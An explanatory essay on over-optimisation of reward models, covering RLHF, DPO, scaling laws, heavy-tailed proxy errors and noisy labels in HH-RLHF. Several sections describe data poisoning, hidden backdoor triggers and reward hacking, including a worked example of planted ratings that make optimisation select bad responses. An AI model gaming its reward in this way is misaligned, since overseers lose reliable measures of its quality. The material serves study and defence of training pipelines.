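# Over-optimisation of models trained on poor or hostile data: how it happens, what it endangers, and how data can be checked and combined safely

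## What is a learned model, and who supplies the data it learns from?

Over-optimisation happens when a developer pushes an imperfect measure of quality so far that the measure keeps rising while the quality itself stalls or falls. In artificial intelligence the measure is very often a *learned model*, a function that a training program has fitted to data rather than one that a programmer wrote rule by rule. To make a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails that people have marked as spam or as legitimate, and the program adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, until it classifies most of the emails as people did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are learned models fitted to enormous amounts of text. Reward models are also learned models. They take a piece of text and return a number meant to represent how much people would like it. A learned score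 like this, used in place of what people actually want, is a *proxy*.

The training program cannot distinguish good marks from bad ones. If a spammer could use the marking button, the program would fit the filter to the spammer's marks just as it does to everyone else's. A *contributor* is anyone whose data enters training, and for a large language model the contributors include millions of people the developer will never meet.

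### How developers build a language model

Developers start with *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes one current pipeline in far more detail than most developers disclose. The team, based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Much of this was synthetic (written by other models), and the team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion such tokens. The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

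The result is a *base model*, which does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a note on the calendar for 2009. Base models also reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

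Next comes *fine-tuning* on examples. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, though the amounts have grown. Lambert puts Alpaca, a well-known set from 2023, at about 10 million tokens and a recent set of reasoning examples at about 10 billion. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for its largest model.

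Fine-tuning can show a model what a good answer looks like, but it cannot easily show that one acceptable answer is better than another. For most of what people want from an assistant, nobody can write a formula for "better", but people can compare two answers, and they find this much easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect *preference data*, records of which of two responses a rater preferred, and optimise the model against them.

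### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad r_i = \ln p_i .$$

Suppose response A has strength 3 and response B has strength 1. Raters should then choose A three times in four. A's score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and B's is 0, and putting the gap of 1.10 into the right-hand formula also gives 0.75. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the gap. The calculation also works in reverse, so if 75 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is 1.10.

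A reward model extends this to text that no rater has compared. Developers usually take a language model, add an output that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimise

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

averaged over all the records. Each record pulls on the scores. With the gap at 1.10, a record that favours B pulls three times as hard as a record that favours A, which is why 25 dissenting votes can balance 75. It also means that a mistaken record has the most leverage where the answer was clearest.

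In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty for drift from the score. This penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values.

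*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score of a response $y$ with

$$\beta \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{start}}(y)},$$

which is large when training has made the response more probable than it was at the start. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences pull the model away from its starting point. Minimising the same loss as before now raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, in the language model itself. The method dates from 2023 and remains in use: the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with a DPO stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DPO saves a good deal of machinery, but the raters matter as much as ever, since a wrong record now acts on the language model with nothing in between.

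For some tasks, a program can check a model's output by running the code it wrote or comparing its mathematical answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning can use the result as its reward. Lambert treats this as the newest kind of post-training, the name for all training that follows pretraining. The K2 Team trained five versions of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following, then merged them and finished with another round of fine-tuning. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training on one or a few processors, distinguishes it sharply from preference tuning, where a learned model scores the output. Even so, a program rewards only what its author thought to test. Verma also describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

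### Who the contributors are

Developers get their data by crawling the web, using public datasets, licensing material, collecting data from the use of their own products, paying people to write or annotate, and generating text with models. This list comes from the guidance for a transparency index for AI developers, which *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies to pretraining. Three kinds of contributor supply this data, and joint training adds organisations as a fourth.

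Web authors supply data for pretraining. According to *Chasing Shadows* (2025), the disclosed data for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, included about 410 billion tokens from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with English Wikipedia and two collections of books. None of these authors agreed to contribute, and most did not know they had. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that a crawler will copy can contribute.

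Paid raters supply the preference data, and some also write example answers for fine-tuning. Developers usually hire them through vendors. Lambert describes a small contract, of about $500,000, as weekly batches delivered over six weeks. He says the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. In his account, models now write most of the example answers, but leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

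Users supply data after the base model exists. Their conversations can become fine-tuning examples. The chatbot Vicuna, for instance, was trained on about 70,000 chats that people had shared through ShareGPT. Users' clicks can become preference data when they give an answer a thumbs-down or choose between two answers shown side by side. Lambert cautions that whether a company trains on those choices or only uses them to compare models depends on the application.

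Organisations that train a model jointly are unusual because they may contribute no text. For example, several hospitals may want a shared model for reading scans but be unable to pool their patients' records. Each hospital computes changes to the model's parameters on its own data and sends only those changes to a central server, which combines them without access to the records. Joint training of this kind can happen at any stage.

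Synthetic data does not add a fifth kind of contributor, since the models that write it learned from people, but it does add a step where errors can enter. For example, UltraFeedback is a widely used collection of preference data rated by a model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that a scoring bug had distorted the ratings, and that correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

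### What can be wrong with the data

That bug is an example of *careless error*, a mistake that nobody intended or gained from. Tired raters who click at random also produce careless error, and when the error really is random, more ratings will tend to average it out.

*Systematic bias* does not average out, because the errors lean the same way. Lambert writes that the raters who supply preference data favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that agree with them, and that the opening of a response sways them more than it should. The choice of raters also matters. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in the experiments that established the RLHF recipe for chatbots, the raters came from a narrow population and wrote almost entirely in English. Wu argues that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong to treat disagreement as noise around a real difference in quality, because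 wording and context shape the preferences people express.

In *self-interested misreporting*, the contributor gains from a false entry but does not want to harm the model. A shopkeeper might fill pages with praise of his own product in the hope that chatbots repeat it. A rater paid per item might invent plausible answers to get through more items. In *deliberate sabotage*, the contributor intends to do damage. Researchers call it *data poisoning* when someone places or alters training data on purpose to change what a model learns, so both the shopkeeper and the saboteur can be poisoning data.

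The harm depends on the kind of bad data as well as the amount. The amount is usually measured by the *contaminated fraction*, the share of data or contributors that is wrong or hostile. Suppose 40 of the 100 raters in the earlier example are bad, and the honest ones still prefer A three times in four. If the 40 pick at random, A gets 65 votes, 45 of them from honest raters. The fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62, but the reward model still ranks A above B. If the 40 are saboteurs who all vote for B, the contaminated fraction is the same, but A gets only 45 votes, the gap becomes −0.20 and the order flips. Saboteurs making up a third of the raters would be enough to force a tie. The *breakdown point* of a method for combining contributions is the contaminated fraction beyond which its result can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

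A stated fraction may count contributors or data, so it helps to check which. One rater among a hundred who supplies a tenth of the comparisons is 1% of the contributors but provides 10% of the data.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to degrade the whole model, so that it answers badly everywhere or fails to train. Ordinary quality tests will usually show that something is wrong, though perhaps not why. Others want to change one behaviour, such as which bank a model recommends, and keep everything else normal. The hardest case for a tester is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A developer who does not know the trigger can run thousands of tests and find nothing wrong.

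### What optimisation does with the errors

A reward model trained on honest data still makes errors, and they tend to be worst where the data was thin. These errors may be tolerable in a model that only sorts or describes. Suppose a reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 correctly and gives the remaining one an absurdly high score. It is excellent on average, but *best-of-N*, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, will select the misscored response whenever it is drawn. That happens about 1% of the time when N is 10 and about 63% of the time when N is 1,000.

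Bad data and over-optimisation are linked because training fits a model to the data, and optimisation then exploits the places where the model is wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a system under training as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function. This can happen without anyone intending it, because optimisation favours outputs with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. Data poisoning makes the problem worse because an attacker can choose which outputs are wrongly scored, and the attack need not lower the reward model's average accuracy enough for a developer to notice.

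Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, whom Lambert quotes, wrote that a pattern found in past figures tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach it uses normally tracks how much it cleans, but if a designer rewards it for using bleach, it pours the bleach down the drain.

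Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the proxy's score, even on new examples, but the score no longer matches what people wanted. In experiments, true quality typically improves for a while before it declines. The usual safeguard is to test the reward model on comparisons kept back from training. This can miss the problem because those comparisons come from the same raters and cover the same ordinary responses, while the optimised system now produces responses that no rater saw.

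## Why can optimising harder against an imperfect model make results worse?

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of responses that no rater has seen. People could judge them, but the differences are small and a smooth curve takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to measure how much the responses had really improved.

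The large model's score is called the *gold score*. It takes little computation, so the team could track both scores throughout optimisation.

### The rise and the fall

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N this has a simple formula. Rank everything the model might write by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of N draws lands at position $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two is

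$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

where the logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat. Best-of-4 costs 0.6 nats, best-of-1,000 costs 5.9 and best-of-60,000 costs 10. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the expression as an upper bound, and ties between scores are one reason the true figure can be lower.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the starting model's gold score to zero, the team fitted

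$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

the second formula being for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ governs how fast quality improves at the start and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. Under the best-of-N formula the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it began at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Since $d$ is a square root, a developer who spends four times the ideal divergence has gained nothing at all.

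These formulas were fitted to data, not derived, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which the team chose after seeing results up to N = 1,000, predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

One question from the experiment shows what the averages are made of: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters selected the answer "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48 and a proxy score of only 0.23. With N = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy score was now 0.90 and the gold score was −0.34. (At N = 30,000 it found an answer about potholes that did well on both, so single questions are much noisier than the average.)

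Larger proxies and more data gave higher peak gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method is a poor guide for the other. Adding the usual penalty for KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

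The same pattern has appeared in newer kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a list of explicit criteria. On medical questions, the gold score rose alongside the proxy for about 240 training steps, peaked at 31.2% and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar collapse at high divergence in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

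### Why the curve turns down

Some disappointment is inevitable whenever anyone selects on a noisy score. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Among responses whose proxy score is $s$ above average, the true value is above average by only

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(value)}}{\text{Var(value)} + \text{Var(error)}}.$$

If value and error vary equally, half of every apparent gain is error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the prize most. Noise of this kind makes the real gain smaller than the proxy indicates, but it cannot make quality fall, because the other half of the gain is real.

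True quality falls only if the proxy's error grows as optimisation proceeds. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will learn that length is good, and optimisation will then produce answers longer than any rater saw, where extra length no longer helps. They suspect that $\beta$ mostly measures this effect, though they did not test it separately. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes one of three outputs. Two are common and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is written 2% of the time and has true acceptability of 0.4. A proxy that mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly but scores the rare one highest, so enough optimisation will end with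 the worst of the three.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and some similar methods, the expected true value can change direction at most once as optimisation increases. It may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, which seems too strong, since it allows for steady improvement. It does mean that a developer with gold scores has at most one peak to look for.

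Where a proxy makes errors matters more than how often it makes them. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its proxy score and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the top response gains $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight as the median one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to calculate the effect of errors in different places. When the proxy reversed the order of the best responses, the results looked acceptable at small divergence and then collapsed. When it ranked the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest, the results were close to ideal at moderate divergence. Tests on held-back comparisons can miss errors in ranking the best responses because they mostly measure accuracy in the middle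 of the range.

### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They imagine a large universe of possible responses, each with a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes each response a relevant candidate with probability $p$. So $p$ measures the overlap between prompts: when it is high, a comparison collected for one prompt is useful for many others. The developer has $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats. Let $\Delta$ be the gain, the amount by which the optimised model's average true score exceeds the starting model's. Then

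$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets two separate limits, and the smaller one binds.

Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model limits the gain because good responses are rare. The starting model chooses without knowing the true scores, so on average its choices are average. To do better, the optimised model has to shift probability towards responses that the starting model would seldom pick, and under a normal distribution these become rare very quickly. Raising the average by $\Delta$ requires a divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. One nat allows at most $1.4\sigma$, and it takes four to allow $2.8\sigma$, which is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw.

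To find the limit set by the data, suppose that the budget is unlimited and the developer extracts all the information in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which a fraction of about $p$ is relevant to the prompt. The developer therefore knows something about roughly $2pM$ candidates and has no reason to think any of the others better than average. The best strategy is to pick the best of those candidates, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. (The extra 1 inside the logarithm covers the option of taking an average response instead.) This argument doesn't depend on the training method, so a better reward model cannot overcome the limit.

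Suppose $p = 0.01$. With 300,000 comparisons, $2pM$ is 6,000, its logarithm is 8.7 and the ceiling is about $4.2\sigma$. With 30 million comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is about $5.2\sigma$, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about one standard deviation.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If it grows more slowly, the developer wastes data, and if it grows faster, the data provide no information to guide the extra optimisation. Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in data justifies raising $K$ by about 4.6 nats.

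This result is more useful for showing how the budget grows than for choosing its value. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and the theory's guarantee that some proxy and dataset come near the ceiling is looser than it first appears. The proof of this guarantee compares every pair within one small set of responses, so 300,000 comparisons rank only 774 responses. The logarithm in the guarantee therefore contains $p\sqrt{2M}$, where the ceiling has $2pM$. In the example with $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 2.0 in the guarantee and 8.7 in the ceiling, so a sensible budget could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

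The theorem also explains the levelling-off better than the fall. Its proxy gives each response its expected true score given all the comparisons, and optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers expected quality. Real reward models instead extrapolate confidently from a few examples. Averaging several reward models or penalising responses with uncertain scores reduces the damage but doesn't remove the cause.

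### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot questions, generated 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, using best-of-N with N up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any N.

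If the theory is right, this peak should rise in a straight line against $\sqrt{\log M}$, and it did so closely. The straight line explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) with clean labels, the range quoted in the paper, and 95% to 96% with noisy labels. A straight line in $M$ itself explained only about half the variation in most settings.

The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth in general. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and many curves look alike over so short a range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted as well as its square root, and very slightly better with noisy labels. With clean labels, the square root fitted the larger proxies better. Each peak was also located using the gold model, so a developer without one would have to guess the best N. The paper lists human preferences and actual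 reinforcement learning as the next things to test.

The slow climb persisted even though 33.6% of the noisy labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. This is encouraging up to a point, but the labels came from the Bradley-Terry formula, which often reverses a preference when two responses are nearly equal and rarely does when one is much better. The wrong labels were therefore mainly on pairs where errors matter least.

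The standard way to raise the highest gold score that optimisation can reach is to collect new comparisons of the optimised model's own outputs. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so each extra round helps less than the one before. They warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

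### What planted ratings do to the curve

Now suppose that some of the ratings are deliberately false. In this made-up example, for 99% of responses, true value and rating error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, and the proxy score is their sum. The other 1% have a true value of −2, but planted ratings cause the proxy to score them above all the others.

The N draws include no planted response with probability $0.99^N$. In that case, best-of-N works normally, and the expected true value is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Otherwise, best-of-N selects a planted response, and the true value is −2.

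| N | KL cost (nats) | Chance of drawing a planted response | Expected true value, honest ratings | Expected true value, 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 2.0 | −1.7 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, because drawing more responses can only raise the maximum. The true value peaks at around N = 11, after 1.5 nats of optimisation, and by N = 64 it is slightly lower than if the developer had taken the first response. Ordinary testing would reveal little of this, because only about 2% of random pairs contain a planted response.

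The 2026 theorem does not cover this case. It assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare does so without knowing which responses are good, and that each label reflects the true scores plus its own independent noise. The guarantee scores each response by the fraction of comparisons it wins, so it relies on mistakes averaging out, and those of colluding contributors do not. A developer with 300,000 comparisons who optimised to the 8.7 nats of the earlier example would go far past the peak in the table. The ceiling on gains may well still hold, since contributors who lie add no information about quality, but it does not prevent the model from getting worse.

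Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result without an attacker in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. In their model, the language model produces a bad output with small probability $\epsilon$. A bad output's true value is 1 lower than a good one's, but the judge (their term for the proxy) scores it $\gamma$ higher. Optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{\lambda\gamma}$, where $\lambda$ is the pressure applied. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 1, half the outputs are bad once $\lambda$ reaches 4.6, and more than 99% are bad at $\lambda = 10$. The judge still looks well calibrated on the starting model's outputs, with a mean squared error of 0.04.

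Checking more of those ordinary outputs is a slow way to find the problem. Suppose 1,000 distinct bad outputs share that 1%. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' bounds, a developer could have experts label more than 180,000 ordinary outputs, correct the judge on each one, and still find most of the optimised model's output bad at $\lambda = 10$. About 20,000 labels would be enough if the developer sampled from the region that optimisation favours. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because it assumes that each label corrects the judge on only one output, and a real judge would also learn something about similar outputs.

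### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument so far has assumed that very large rating errors are rare, as under a normal distribution, where an error of ten standard deviations essentially never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns behave this way, and one day's change can outweigh the rest of the year's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a divergence budget may give no protection.

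Suppose a model raises its average proxy score by 1 by writing responses that the proxy overrates by at least $t$. It needs to write them a fraction $1/t$ of the time. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, reaching that frequency requires a KL divergence from the original model of 2.5 nats when $t$ is 5 and 5.0 nats when $t$ is 10, so exploiting larger errors takes a bigger change to the model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^3$ chance of exceeding $t$, the required divergence is only 0.08 nats when $t$ is 100 and 0.013 nats when $t$ is 1,000. In this case, exploiting larger errors takes a smaller change, because the model needs to write the overrated responses so rarely.

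Kwa and colleagues show that this holds for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any proxy score a developer names and any divergence budget, however small, some model reaches that score within the budget. That model almost always writes ordinary responses but occasionally writes one that the proxy vastly overrates, so its true quality is about the same as the starting model's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the divergence penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided the theory sets no upper bound on it.

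*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a family of tails described by a parameter $\theta$, which is 2 for tails like the normal distribution's and below 1 for heavy ones. The largest of $n$ draws grows roughly as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. When $n$ goes from a thousand to a million, the maximum grows by a factor of 1.4 with $\theta = 2$ and by a factor of 4 with $\theta = 1/2$. The square-root law depends on normal tails, so it changes when $\theta$ does.

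They also replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare response much more heavily. In the illustration with the $1/t^3$ tail, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 4.6 to 6.9 as $t$ increases from 100 to 1,000, while the KL divergence falls. Limiting the Rényi divergence therefore caps the proxy score that a model can reach through rare extremes, and in their experiments it kept proxy and gold scores closer together.

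It is less clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores and found nothing worth exploiting. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a small fraction of the possible sequences, and the models date from around 2023.

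Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because a response with a large error probably gets it from some feature that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues show that even an unbiased proxy can go wrong this way. If errors are large for mediocre responses and zero for very good and very bad ones, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually selects mediocre responses. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

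Someone who plants ratings creates this dependence on purpose by giving bad responses the highest scores, and the errors need not be extreme. If planted responses make up 1% of the original model's output, a tuned model can write nothing else at a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the original. Limiting the divergence to one nat still allows the planted share to rise to 36%, and a limit of a tenth of a nat allows 8%.

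## How much damage do careless or unreliable ratings do?

Most bad ratings are not part of an attack. Much of the research on bad ratings uses HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing.

### How often are ordinary ratings wrong?

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, checked the ratings in HH-RLHF against eight top-ranked public reward models. For 7.11% of the comparisons, none of the models matched the rater's choice. Agreement was low for another 18.66%, bringing the total to more than a quarter of the dataset.

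A reward model can be wrong when it disagrees with a person, so the team also read a sample of the records and identified six sources of unreliability. Only one of the six is an ordinary mistake. In one record, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The rater preferred a reply that went on about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

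Another three sources are honest differences between people. Some questions, such as where to travel, have no best answer unless the rater knows who is asking. Some raters want a direct answer where others want a follow-up question. Raters who agree on what matters may still disagree about how serious a flaw must be to count. These differences explained 94% of the disagreements among the team's own readers.

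The last two sources are flaws in the replies. Both replies may give harmful advice, or both may be false or irrelevant. The original raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a separate analysis, also reports toxic material in both the training and test sets, despite earlier efforts to remove it.

Because 160,000 records are too many to reread by hand, Yeh and colleagues cleaned the data by group. They flipped the label wherever the whole committee disagreed with the rater, because 64% of the clear mistakes were in that group. They kept the records that reflected differences of taste. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, they deleted the low-agreement records, in which both replies were often bad. They then used DPO to train one model on the original data and another on the cleaned data, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the two on 100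 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. With three other preference-tuning methods, it won or tied between 71% and 73% of the time.

The improvement is real but smaller than it sounds, because ties count as successes. The team also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but it tested each model on its own version of the test set, and a cleaned test set is probably easier to predict. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the team used reward models to identify bad ratings, then used GPT-4o and another reward model to judge the results. If all of these models favour long answers, removing votes for short ones will appear to improve the results.

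Cleaning can also backfire. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most reliable one deleted every record whose label didn't match the majority vote of six reward models. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained system's replies, and the result when Yeh and Li flipped the disputed labels instead of deleting the records.

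| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed records deleted | Disputed records flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping disputed labels helped on HH-RLHF and hurt on every other dataset. If the committee is right about half of 100 disputed records, deleting them removes 50 errors and 50 good votes, while flipping them corrects 50 errors and introduces 50 new ones. Where both replies are bad, neither label is useful for training, which may be part of the reason flipping did so badly on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods gave a lower score than no cleaning at all.

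### Do raters notice when the record is wrong?

Cleaning by vote relies on the record showing what each rater chose. Wu tested whether people would notice if it didn't. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants, and gave each 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a page showed the selected reply and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

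Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people never objected at all. Given two replies about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other, which confused Lucifer with a planet, the same person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure does not mean that most people changed their minds, because only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped-in reply. Another 34.5% described the reply the person had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). The page also showed one reply at a time, whereas many professional rating tools keep both on screen. The experiment does show that asking raters to justify their choices is a weak check on whether the system recorded them correctly.

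The participants also agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Anthropic's researchers and its raters had agreed 63% of the time. If two people judge independently and are equally accurate, 63% agreement means each picks the better reply about three times in four.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu next swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's training records. He trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on untouched comparisons. He measured accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply scored higher, and the margin, how much higher it scored on average. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the small model and 32.6% for the large one. Accuracy barely changed. In the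 small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. If honest raters choose A over B with probability $p$ and chance flips a fraction $s$ of the labels, the recorded share for A is

$$p' = s + (1-2s)\,p.$$

In the earlier example, raters choose A three times in four and the fitted gap is 1.10. With 10% of labels flipped, A's share drops to 70% and the gap to 0.85. With 30% flipped, the share is 60% and the gap 0.41. A stays ahead until half the labels are flipped, when the gap reaches zero. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it hardly changes while the gap shrinks. The gap halves when 23% of labels are flipped, which is between Wu's two results.

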